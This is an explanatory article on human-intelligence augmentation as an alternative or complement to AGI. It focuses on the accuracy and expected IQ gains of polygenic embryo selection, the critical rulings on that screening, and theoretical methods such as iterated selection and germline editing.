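# Human-intelligence augmentation as a path to superhuman capability, and who would have access to it

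## What human-intelligence augmentation is

Human-intelligence augmentation means making people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Methods, both existing and proposed, include selecting embryos by their genes, editing DNA, drugs, brain implants, and public-health measures such as removing lead from drinking water. The existing ones give small gains, and nobody has yet demonstrated large ones. The subject gets much more attention than these results alone would attract because some writers on the long-term future connect it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. They expect that much smarter people would either handle the arrival of AGI better or not need it. Whether they are right depends on the biology, the timing, and who gets to use the technology.

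### Intelligence, and how much more of it

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, a January 2026 essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen under the pen name TsviBT, gives a detailed working definition of augmentation, which it calls human intelligence amplification (HIA). Benson-Tilsen, who works on the technology and wants it built, defines it as any method that raises a living person's intelligence, or that gives some future people a higher expected intelligence than they would have had by default. The second half of the definition covers genetic methods. These act before birth, so there is no earlier version of the person to compare with, only an average over the children the parents might otherwise have had.

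Writers use "amplification", "enhancement" and "augmentation" more or less interchangeably. *New cause area*, a March 2026 forum post arguing for more funding, lists all three. Its author avoids "enhancement", however, because the word seems to presume a settled idea of which people are better, a presumption he considers central to eugenics.

TsviBT defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where the limiting factor is thinking, rather than strength, stamina or money. This broad definition includes mathematics and engineering, but also judgement, wisdom, creativity, memory, taste and even political charisma. It excludes kindness, emotional regulation, determination and conscientiousness, which he counts as cognitive traits of another sort. In practice the definition narrows considerably toward IQ, because a trait that nobody can measure is hard to raise on purpose, and IQ is the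 part of intelligence that people can measure easily. That leaves out wisdom, which the definition includes, as well as kindness and determination, which it already excluded. TsviBT concedes that raising only what is easy to measure could distort people somehow. This matters because much of the hope for augmentation concerns what clever people would choose to do.

*SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), a call for research projects, counts a method as genuine augmentation only if it makes people better at solving hard problems. A method would not qualify if it only helped people stay awake longer, feel more cheerful, recover from mental fog, or score higher on a test without thinking better elsewhere.

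Weak augmentation adds a few IQ points. Strong augmentation adds something like 30 to 50, which TsviBT describes as the step from average to genius, or from genius to world-class genius. That description overstates the effect of the lower figure, since an average person who gained 30 points would stand at about one in 44. TsviBT (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, had earlier set a much higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, because getting safely through the creation of AGI probably requires solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available. A gain of 30 to 50 points would bring ordinary people only to levels that some people already reach, so an argument that relies on minds beyond the human range needs much more than "strong" augmentation in the current sense.

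### The IQ scale and its upper end

An IQ score is a rank. Psychologists give a test to a sample of the population, set the average result at 100, and stretch or squeeze the scale so that one standard deviation is 15 points. If scores follow the bell curve all the way up, the rarities are these:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
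| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 31,500 |
| 190 | 6 | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 205 | 7 | about 1 in 780 billion |

The bottom rows are pure extrapolation. Demographers estimate that somewhat over 100 billion people have ever been born, so if the curve is taken literally, probably nobody has ever had an IQ of 205. Scores become unreliable well below that level. A norming sample of 2,000 people would be expected to include two or three who score 145 or above, but only 0.06 who score 160 or above. A score of 160 therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because the sample almost certainly included nobody at that level. Tests also have too few hard questions near the top, where one mistake can lower a score by several points, and any group selected for very high scores includes people who were lucky that day and would do worse on a retest.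 Practice also raises scores.

The IQ scale ranks people rather than measuring an amount of thinking, so the 30-point steps from 100 to 130 and from 130 to 160 may not represent equal differences in what a person can do. The scale also would not show a gain that everyone shared. If a whole population became 30 points better at the tests, psychologists would re-norm them and the average would return to 100. Something like this happened for much of the twentieth century, when average performance rose by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect.

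The curve shows why strong augmentation differs from weak augmentation in kind as well as degree. If a random tenth of a population gained 7.5 points each, the number of people at 160 or above would grow by a factor of about 1.6. If only one person in a hundred used a method that added 45 points, that number would grow about fiftyfold, because every user who started at 115 or above would reach at least 160. Both figures assume that the gain is the same at every starting level, which no experiment has established.

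### What "superhuman" could mean

A superintelligence is a mind or system far beyond the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes a system that can do what a typical human mind does, only much faster. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many general domains. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this last form to the gap between humans and other animals.

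Enhanced humans have essentially no chance of matching the speed of digital hardware. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports his estimates that digital components could run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. No change to genes or brain chemistry would close a gap that large. Copying a whole brain into a computer might, but TsviBT, who includes such emulation among his methods, considers it dangerous because partial success could be a major advance towards AGI.

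Collective superintelligence is the most attainable form, since strong augmentation on a large scale would put far more first-rate minds to work on problems that people can divide up. How much this would achieve is disputed. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* calculated, from four lists of important discoveries, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He concluded that science is poorly organised and that the number of geniuses hardly matters. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, a physicist, recalled that the first graphene experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple, but that a few years later a publishable result required stacking flawless sheets of material with wires placed between them. The commenter had not published his analysis, and either explanation fits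 the decline. The decline does suggest that doubling the number of able researchers would fall well short of doubling discovery. The counts don't show whether abler researchers, as opposed to more of them, would escape the same decline.

It is uncertain whether augmentation could raise the quality of human thought to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom as thinking that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Such a population would be superhuman in a plain sense, but it might still not be superintelligent. One reader of those notes took the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and replaced "machine" with "person". Another objected that even someone three standard deviations above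 John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become expert in every field. An enhanced person would still have only one brain and one working life, which limits how close they could come to meeting a definition that demands near-universal superiority.

### How the idea developed

The earliest versions relied on tools and methods rather than biology. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956. *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), an online reading list, groups it with the closing chapters of his *Introduction to Cybernetics*, on the "amplification of selection". Ashby thought that solving a problem largely consists in selecting the right answer from many wrong ones, and that a machine might multiply a person's power of selection much as an engine multiplies the power of an arm. Douglas Engelbart's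 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* followed in 1962. He treated a person together with language, tools, methods and training as one system, and aimed to improve that system without changing the brain. Much of personal computing grew out of his programme.

Good's 1965 argument, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, shifted attention to machines. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the two lines of thought in his essay on the "technological singularity". He thought that amplifying human intelligence, chiefly by joining people more closely to computers, could be an easier way to create superhuman minds than building them from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He also worried that amplification for individuals would create a sinister elite.

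Bostrom's 2014 book systematically covered biological methods as one of the paths to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, he expected modest gains from nutrition, possibly very large ones from genetics, and little from brain implants, which carry health risks and have to compete with eyes and ears that already work well. He thought biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough incremental progress, but found the path to AI less clear. Since then, AI has advanced quickly, while enhancement has produced no more than modest gains.

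Interest revived anyway, perhaps for that reason. Much of the discussion takes place on the forum LessWrong, whose index of posts on the subject, *Intelligence amplification*, has entries going back to 2009. Several of the more popular ones are recent, including TsviBT's overview of October 2024 and "How to Make Superbabies" of February 2025, which drew 361 comments. There is also a small amount of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, opened a 2026 round of $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" and expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November. TsviBT is one of the people who recommend the grants.

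### Two claims about AGI

Advocates make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that augmentation could come before AGI and improve how people handle it when it arrives. The usual argument is that smarter researchers would solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, where present researchers have failed. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) attributes this hope to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, and notes that it assumes someone has first delayed AGI. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* gives a milder version, in which enhancing human cognition first is "perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence".

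The other claim is that augmentation could make AGI unnecessary. TsviBT argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and inventing things, the main stated reasons for building AGI would lose their force, and "human intelligence can replace hypothetical AGI". This would take more augmentation than solving alignment, for which a few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough. Augmented people would have to supply most of what people want from AGI, cheaply and quickly enough that people are content to do without it. They would also have to remain an adequate substitute for as long as anyone can build AGI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's position is somewhere between the two claims, because it describes enhancement as "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI", which implies that the AI exists.

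The argument also depends on what people mean by AGI. *FAQ*, which defends genetic methods against the objection that AGI will come too soon, uses the term only for a system whose fluid intelligence and capacity for self-improvement would probably let it take over the world shortly after its creation. That is much closer to superintelligence than to a system that matches people at most cognitive work, so a forecast for one kind of system does not apply to the other.

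Both claims are ultimately about extinction risk, the probability that humanity dies out. Many of the sources discuss existential risk instead, which also covers outcomes where people survive but permanently lose the chance of a good future. TsviBT assumes that any genuine AGI built before somebody solves alignment would kill everyone. A reader who thinks that less likely will find his argument for the urgency of augmentation weaker.

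### Three patterns of access

General access means that anyone who wants augmentation can have it, whatever their income or country. Paid access means that anyone who can afford it can have it. Restricted access means that a government, company or other gatekeeper chooses who gets it, using criteria such as loyalty, test scores or supposed moral character.

TsviBT assumes general access throughout his analysis of risk. He considers restricting access mostly infeasible and ethically fraught, and he argues that society has a strong claim to equal access to genetic methods in particular, because the same techniques let parents lower their children's risk of disease. But he expects equal access only in the medium term, after an expensive early stage, so even the future he prefers probably includes a period when people must pay for access. Even general access to a genetic method would exclude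 everyone already born.

Patterns of access matter to the AGI claims because they determine whose abilities grow. TsviBT reasons that the majority in a society normally keeps dangerous minorities in check through disapproval and regulation. A technology that empowers only a few may let them escape that control, or tempt them to try, while one that empowers nearly everyone strengthens the majority too. Yet in the later essay he also allows that restricted access might be easier to defend as a way to reduce the risk from AGI, since one could imagine giving augmentation only to people who would use it well. The two remarks are compatible only if whoever selects those people chooses wisely. A critic replying to *New cause area* doubted that advocates would have any say, because once the technology exists, voters decide how to use it in democracies and a handful of rulers decide elsewhere. He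 gave the example of two neighbouring countries, one of which embraces genetic augmentation while the other bans it. Only the first could then have general access, and he expected it to treat the second as inferior.

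## Choosing embryos by predicted intelligence

Embryo selection is the only genetic method of augmentation that parents can already buy. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and someone has to choose which to implant first. A few American companies will now estimate each embryo's future intelligence and rank the embryos accordingly. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* quotes a fertility doctor who offers the test to her patients and stresses that it neither alters genes nor guarantees a result. Because the parents are choosing among children they could have had anyway, the gain depends on how much those possible children differ and how much of that difference a test can detect.

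### From egg collection to transfer

An IVF cycle begins with hormone injections, which make several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, an embryologist fertilises them, and the embryos grow in the laboratory for five or six days. The embryologist then takes a few cells from each surviving embryo's outer layer, which will become the placenta, and freezes the embryo while a laboratory copies and reads the cells' DNA. Many clinics already do this to find missing or extra chromosomes, or single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis.

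The new step is using software to calculate a polygenic score from each embryo's DNA. The score is a prediction made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. One company can test the cells and another can calculate the score. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how Genomic Prediction tested embryos only for health risks, but customers could forward the raw data to Nucleus Genomics for predictions of height, IQ and handedness.

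The clinic then thaws the embryo the parents have chosen and transfers it to the womb. Most clinics transfer one embryo at a time because twin pregnancies are riskier. If the transfer fails, they try the next embryo in the ranking. *How to have Polygenically Screened Children* points out that every clinic has to rank its embryos somehow, and usually an embryologist examines them under a microscope and picks the best-looking one. That choice is probably close to random with respect to intelligence, so the gain from using a score should be measured against choosing an embryo at random.

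### Building a score and testing it on siblings

The estimated effects come from genome-wide association studies. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. They look at several million places where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA and check whether carriers of each variant score higher or lower on average. Each difference is tiny and the estimates are noisy, so researchers shrink the less certain ones towards zero. They also adjust the estimates because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. To score a new person or an embryo, they multiply the number of copies of each variant (none, one or two) by its estimated effect and add up the results.

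The standard measure of a polygenic score's accuracy is the share of the variance in a trait that the score explains. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* (Lin et al., 2025) cites best results among unrelated people of 11% for cognitive abilities, 14% for years of schooling and 18% for educational achievement.

Figures like these can mislead parents who are choosing between embryos. If a variant happens to be common in a prosperous region with good schools, people who carry it will do better on tests, and the variant will appear to have an effect even if it does nothing in the brain. Parents who carry variants that help with learning may also provide a more bookish home, and the score includes both benefits to their children. People also tend to have children with partners of similar education, which concentrates helpful variants in the same families and inflates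 the apparent effect of each. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, an opinion article that calls for regulation, emphasizes the first problem.

Family-level effects don't help to tell one couple's embryos apart, since they would all have the same parents, home and neighbourhood. The embryos differ only in which half of each parent's genes they received by chance. The same is true of ordinary siblings, so if the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on the test, the score reflects an effect of the genes themselves. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* defends using family-level effects for most purposes, arguing that they matter to people's lives, but names embryo selection as the setting where prediction within families counts.

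Herasight, another company that sells embryo scores, ran such a test. According to *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, its score explained 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Among 4,642 sibling pairs in the same database, the relation between score and test result was about 88% as strong, which lowers the variance explained to 12.6%. Lin and colleagues found a larger drop in a different set of families, so it is unclear how much predictive power other scores would lose.

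### The expected gain

The gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo is the product of two numbers:

**expected gain = expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws × standard deviation of the predicted part among siblings**

The first number depends only on the number of embryos. If someone draws values at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest will average 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. This average keeps rising with more draws, but very slowly.

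The expected gain also depends on how much predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos. If a score explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ, its predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*² points. Only about half of the genetic variance in a population is between siblings, so the standard deviation among one couple's embryos is about 15 × √(*R*²/2). For a score that explains 19% of the variance, this is about 4.6 points. The higher-scoring of two embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the couple's mean, so choosing it would gain 0.56 × 4.6, or 2.6 points. Choosing the best of five would gain 5.4 points, and the best of ten 7.1.

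| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain if the score explains 5% | Gain if it explains 19% | Gain if it explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

The last column reproduces the best-known estimates in the field, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Assuming a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, they estimated a gain of about 4 IQ points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten and 24 from the best of a thousand. These numbers assume a score that could explain half of all the variance in IQ, which is roughly everything that genes contribute on some estimates and far more than any existing score explains, yet people still quote them as though they described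 the technology. Even with these estimates, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

A single round of embryo selection is weak augmentation because extra embryos add less and less. In the table's 19% column, going from five embryos to ten adds less than two points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only three and a half. To gain 30 points, the lower end of what TsviBT calls strong augmentation, a couple would need about 18,000 embryos with Shulman and Bostrom's standard deviation of 7.5 points, or more than ten billion with one of 4.6. Larger gains would need selection over several laboratory generations or a different method.

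### What measured scores add

In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues published the first careful estimate with a real score in *Cell*, and it was discouraging. They combined theory with simulated embryos, using a score that explained about 5% of the variance in cognitive ability despite being trained on some 300,000 people. They estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten, a little below what the formula gives. An earlier cost-benefit analysis by the essayist Gwern Branwen, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, also estimated about 3 points for the best of ten, using the genetics of 2016. Branwen put the ceiling for selection on common variants at about 9 points.

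Companies now claim gains two or three times as large as Karavani's team found. When Herasight launched its service in 2025, Astral Codex Ten reported that the company claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points. The formula gives about the same range for six to twenty embryos, using Herasight's own estimate of its predictor's accuracy among siblings, corrected for the unreliability of the intelligence test.

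In September 2026, Nucleus introduced a set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to the news site Freedom Bunker, the company's white paper gives an expected gap of 14.3 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and 10.8 points for five. Parents would not gain the whole gap, because few would otherwise deliberately implant the lowest-scoring embryo. The white paper acknowledges that the gain over an average embryo is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

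All four numbers follow from a single claim that the score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability when Nucleus tests it between siblings. That makes the standard deviation among embryos 4.6 points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of ten random draws is 3.08 standard deviations, or 14.2 points. For five draws it is 2.33 standard deviations, or 10.7 points. The small differences from the stated numbers are due to rounding. The 14-point headline therefore adds no information beyond the 19%, and if the 19% is right, the average gain from ten embryos is 7 points.

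It is harder to say whether to accept the 19%. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post in his newsletter The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of 6 points with ten embryos. He meant this as the most that a perfect score of the usual kind could deliver, and he put the accuracy of the scores then available at 4.9%. Under the formula, a gain of 6 points corresponds to a score that explains 13 or 14% of the variance. Nucleus claims that its score already explains more than that while capturing only 62% of the common genetic variance, which would mean that a perfect score could explain around 30%.

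Part of this disagreement may come from the quality of the intelligence tests. A short, noisy test makes genes look less important than they are, and Nucleus adjusts for that. If Gusev's ceiling is based on unadjusted results from a similar test, the same adjustment would raise it to nearly 8 points. That is just above what Nucleus claims, so Nucleus would still have to be remarkably close to the limit.

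The companies have not made it easy for outsiders to test their scores on siblings whose data played no part in building them. Herasight's validation study appeared in a journal without the details of how the company constructs its score. All three reviewers had asked for those details, and one strongly recommended rejection. The editors accepted the paper with a note acknowledging that nobody can independently verify the accuracy it reports. Herasight also ran the same tests on a weaker score built from public data and says that the general pattern held. It estimates that its score explains about 20% of the variance between siblings after correction, which is very close to Nucleus's estimate. The agreement is less reassuring because both companies drew their main evidence from siblings in the same database. When Herasight entered the market, it attacked Nucleus's earlier predictions as misleading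 and unreliable.

### Between the ranking and the birth

The formula gives the expected gain if the top-ranked embryo becomes a child, but often that embryo doesn't lead to a birth. If a couple has five embryos, a score as accurate as Nucleus claims, and a 50% chance of a birth from each transfer, the first transfer works half the time, with the full expected gain of 5.4 points. If it fails, they try the second embryo, which has an expected gain of 2.3 points over a random pick, then the third, which has none, and then the last two, which are expected to do worse than a random pick. Across all such couples who have a child, the expected gain is about 3 points.

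Many patients don't have five good embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled two real groups of IVF patients and counted the losses at each stage: eggs that yielded no usable embryo, chromosomal abnormalities, damage from freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. The gain fell from the theoretical 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. If losses stayed the same, a score as strong as Nucleus claims would raise those figures to roughly 0.9 and 1.6. Infertile patients are an unfavourable case, though. A younger couple with no fertility problem would usually get more embryos, and any couple can go through a second or third cycle before choosing, if they can bear the cost and discomfort.

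No one has yet checked the predictions against children born from embryos chosen this way. *Foretelling the Future*, a medical review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. The first baby selected as an embryo using polygenic scores was born in 2020, so the oldest of these children are only now reaching an age when IQ tests are informative. A trial that randomly assigned couples to choose embryos with or without scores would need about 140 children in each group for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Such a trial is feasible but would take most of a decade.

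Defenders can fairly answer that the sibling studies are nearly as good as a trial, because siblings, like embryos from the same parents, differ genetically by chance. But the siblings in the UK Biobank were mostly born between the late 1930s and 1970 and grew up in Britain. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that scores generally predict best in people who resemble those in the original studies. A child born in California in 2027 differs from those siblings in schooling, diet and much else, and nobody knows how much less accurate the scores are for such children.

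### A short test, a narrow population and correlated traits

The "IQ" in these scores is mainly a result on the UK Biobank's verbal-numerical reasoning test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, the correlation between their two results is only about 0.6. The companies revise their estimates upwards because of this. They argue that genes affect a person's underlying ability, while tiredness and lucky guesses affect only the test result, so a noisy test understates the relation between genes and ability. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. For Herasight's score, this raises the expected gain from choosing among five embryos from 4.4 points to 5.5.

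The correction is a sound way to remove random error, but it can't make a test of verbal and numerical reasoning cover everything in a full IQ battery, let alone judgement or creativity. To partly address this, Herasight tried the score on 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, using ten different tests, and found a relation only slightly weaker than in Britain. The sample is small, but the result makes it unlikely that the score predicts only skill at one short test.

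Ancestry makes a larger difference. The big genetic studies have mostly studied people of European descent. The variants they identify are often only markers near the causal variant, and a marker that is usually inherited with that variant in one population may not be in another. Herasight found that, relative to European Americans, its score kept 89% of its predictive strength among Hispanic Americans, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. The expected gain shrinks in the same proportion, so with five embryos, a couple of European descent could expect to gain 5.5 points and an African American couple about 3.6. These comparisons used unrelated children rather than siblings, and the East Asian group had only 136 of them. Since most African Americans also have some European ancestry, the score would probably predict even less well in Nigeria or Kenya.

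Selecting embryos for one trait can change others, because a single genetic variant often affects several traits. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), an Italian report on Nucleus, cites analyses that link selection for educational success with more bipolar disorder. Researchers have also worried about autism and anorexia. Herasight left educational attainment out of its score and looked for side effects on 20 psychological traits among several thousand American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, fewer psychotic-like experiences and slightly fewer sleep problems, with no increase in autistic traits.

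That is good evidence against a large harm in childhood. It is weaker evidence about bipolar disorder, which seldom appears before the late teens, and the comparison was again between unrelated children, so the advantages of a prosperous home could explain part of the result. Even if traits shared no genes, selecting for intelligence would limit selection for other traits. A couple with five embryos can choose the one with the highest predicted IQ or the one with the lowest predicted risk of diabetes, and these will usually be different embryos. Branwen therefore recommends ranking embryos on many traits at once, which he expects to produce more total benefit, but this would raise intelligence by less than the figures above.

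### The professional and advertising rulings

In December 2025 the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, concluded that polygenic embryo screening was "a nascent and unproven technology" that doctors should not yet use in the clinic. According to MeteoWeb, the society would allow it only in research supervised by an ethics board, and does not consider selecting for traits such as height and IQ part of reproductive medicine. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, lists warnings about the screening from several other professional societies.

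The objections here mix two claims, that the technology is unproven and that doctors have no business selecting for intelligence. More data could resolve the first but not the second, and the sibling studies already partly address the first. Supporters reply mainly to that one. Astral Codex Ten describes polygenic screening as a natural extension of two technologies that already work, the genetic testing of embryos and the polygenic score. That description is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the combined effect will be in an ordinary clinic.

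The other ruling, on advertising, came from the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers. It reviewed the marketing for Nucleus's IVF service and published its decision about a week before Sadeghi announced Vitruvian. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division found Nucleus had overstated its accuracy in predicting disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. The division recommended that Nucleus stop implying that the service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. It reasoned that an average benefit across a large group does not show that a test can reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker found no ruling on the appeal.

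The division's reasoning holds even if every number in the Vitruvian white paper is right. Full siblings' IQs vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. If the predicted differences have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the differences the score cannot predict have one of about 9.5. With two embryos, the one with the higher score would be the more intelligent about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With five, the top-scoring embryo would be the most intelligent a little more than one time in three. Karavani and colleagues found that even for height, which is much easier to predict, most of the children with the highest scores in large families were not the tallest. A couple who pick the top-scoring embryo of five can therefore expect a gain of about 5 points on Nucleus's figures, if the transfer succeeds, but they still have about a 30%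 chance of a child whose IQ is below the average of the children they might have had.

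## Genetic methods that could go beyond the human range

One round of embryo selection cannot produce strong augmentation, because thousands of variants affect intelligence, and those that raise it and those that lower it mostly cancel out in any one embryo. Going further would require repeating the selection many times, with each round building on the last, or changing the DNA at many sites. Nobody has yet produced a child by either route, so the gains that proponents quote are all theoretical calculations.

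### Fifty points from an existing score

TsviBT's overview gives the simplest calculation. A published polygenic score explains a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. If a laboratory could build a genome whose score was ten standard deviations above the population average, the child's expected IQ would be 3.3 standard deviations above average, a gain of 50 points. Nucleus claims that its own score explains 19% of the variance, which would raise the gain to 65 points.

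The calculation doesn't correct for the part of the correlation that comes from family background. If a third of the predicted difference disappeared in comparisons within families, the 50 points would become 33. The calculation also assumes that the score predicts as well at ten standard deviations as among ordinary people. In a database of half a million people, the highest score would typically be about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so nobody has data on a genome twice as far out.

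### Selecting over many rounds

Iterated embryo selection is the oldest of the proposals. *New Paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates it to 2009, when Carl Shulman described it. Researchers would make a batch of embryos, read their DNA and keep those with the highest genetic scores. They would take stem cells from these embryos, turn the cells into eggs and sperm, and combine them to make the next batch. Only an embryo from the last batch would go into a womb. Shulman and Nick Bostrom thought this could compress many generations of selection into "a few years or less".

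Adding rounds of selection raises the gain far more than adding embryos to a single round. With a score that explains 19% of the variance, choosing the best of a hundred embryos once would gain 11.6 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten in each of ten rounds would gain 71 points if the embryos in every round varied as much as those in the first. Shulman and Bostrom, who assumed a much better score, estimated a gain of at most 65 points from five rounds of choosing the best of ten, and at most 130 from ten rounds. They expected the real gains to be lower because of diminishing returns.

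The returns diminish because selection uses up variation. If a laboratory starts with one couple and keeps crossing the descendants, the embryos soon become alike and inbred. Starting with many donors avoids this, but then the child is only a distant relative of each donor. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* points out that the intended parents could restore the relationship by crossing the final embryos with their own cells, but this would undo most of the gain. Branwen guessed that the process would take about a dozen rounds and cost between $1 million and $100 million.

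In 2022 a biologist who blogs as Metacelsus proposed a shortcut called iterated meiotic selection. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, a cell with two sets of chromosomes shuffles them and passes on one set. Researchers would trigger meiosis in cultured stem cells, choose the best of the resulting one-set cells, fuse two of them into a new two-set cell, and repeat the process. They would not need to make an embryo until the end. Because reading a cell's DNA destroys the cell, the one-set cells would have to multiply in culture, leaving some copies to read and others to use.

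This method also selects more efficiently. Scores for the shuffled sets from one parent have half the standard deviation of scores in the whole population, so choosing the best of a hundred from each of two parents gains about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for choosing the best of a hundred embryos. At that rate, four rounds would reach the ten standard deviations in TsviBT's calculation, though it would probably take more because variation would shrink. He estimates that, if someone develops the method, it could exceed ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work.

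Chromosome selection would let a laboratory choose which chromosomes a child inherits instead of leaving it to chance. Everyone has two copies of each of the 22 chromosomes that don't determine sex. If a laboratory could take the better copy of each one from both parents, the child's score would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average for those parents' children. With the 12% score, that is 19 IQ points, more than choosing the best of a thousand embryos would give with Nucleus's score. If the laboratory could instead take the best two copies of each chromosome from ten unrelated donors, the gain would exceed ten standard deviations in one step. The gains are so large because the laboratory wouldn't have to wait for 44 good chromosomes to turn up together in one embryo.

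*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selecting at this stage would add about 30 IQ points, given a genetic score that explained about a third of the variance in intelligence. There is no established way to read the DNA of a sperm or egg and then use that same cell. Biologists can move single chromosomes between cultured cells, but nobody has assembled a complete set of chosen chromosomes.

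### Editing many sites

Germline editing changes the DNA in an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child's descendants can inherit the change. It can introduce variants that neither parent carries, but according to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. A gain of 30 points would therefore require at least 200 changes, counting a site twice if an editor has to change both copies. If half the changes had no effect, it would require at least 400.

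No one can make that many changes accurately in a single embryo, so proponents suggest repeatedly editing a line of stem cells. Researchers would edit a few sites, grow single cells into colonies, sequence the colonies' DNA, and continue with one that had the right changes and no serious errors. At ten changes a round, 200 would take 20 rounds. Discarding bad colonies would avoid many of the errors that make embryo editing dangerous. But cells pick up new mutations as they divide, so a long programme would need repeated checks of the whole genome.

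Visscher and colleagues modelled editing up to ten sites for each of five common diseases. They chose the variants most strongly associated with each disease in genetic studies, assumed that these variants cause it, and calculated the lifetime risk for people carrying the protective versions.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
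| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The model predicted even larger changes in some risk factors. For example, editing five sites would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. The predicted effects are this large for high cholesterol, heart disease and diabetes because a few rare variants protect strongly against them and almost everyone lacks those variants.

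The paper did not model intelligence, though it says that editing might one day change intelligence on a large scale. Nobody has found rare variants that raise intelligence as strongly as some rare variants lower cholesterol, so the paper's modest result for depression is a better guide to what editing could do for intelligence. If each changed copy added 0.15 IQ points, changing both copies at ten sites would add 3 points, less than choosing the best of five embryos by a good polygenic score. The paper shows how much editing could do when the right variants exist, but it doesn't show that a few edits could produce a genius.

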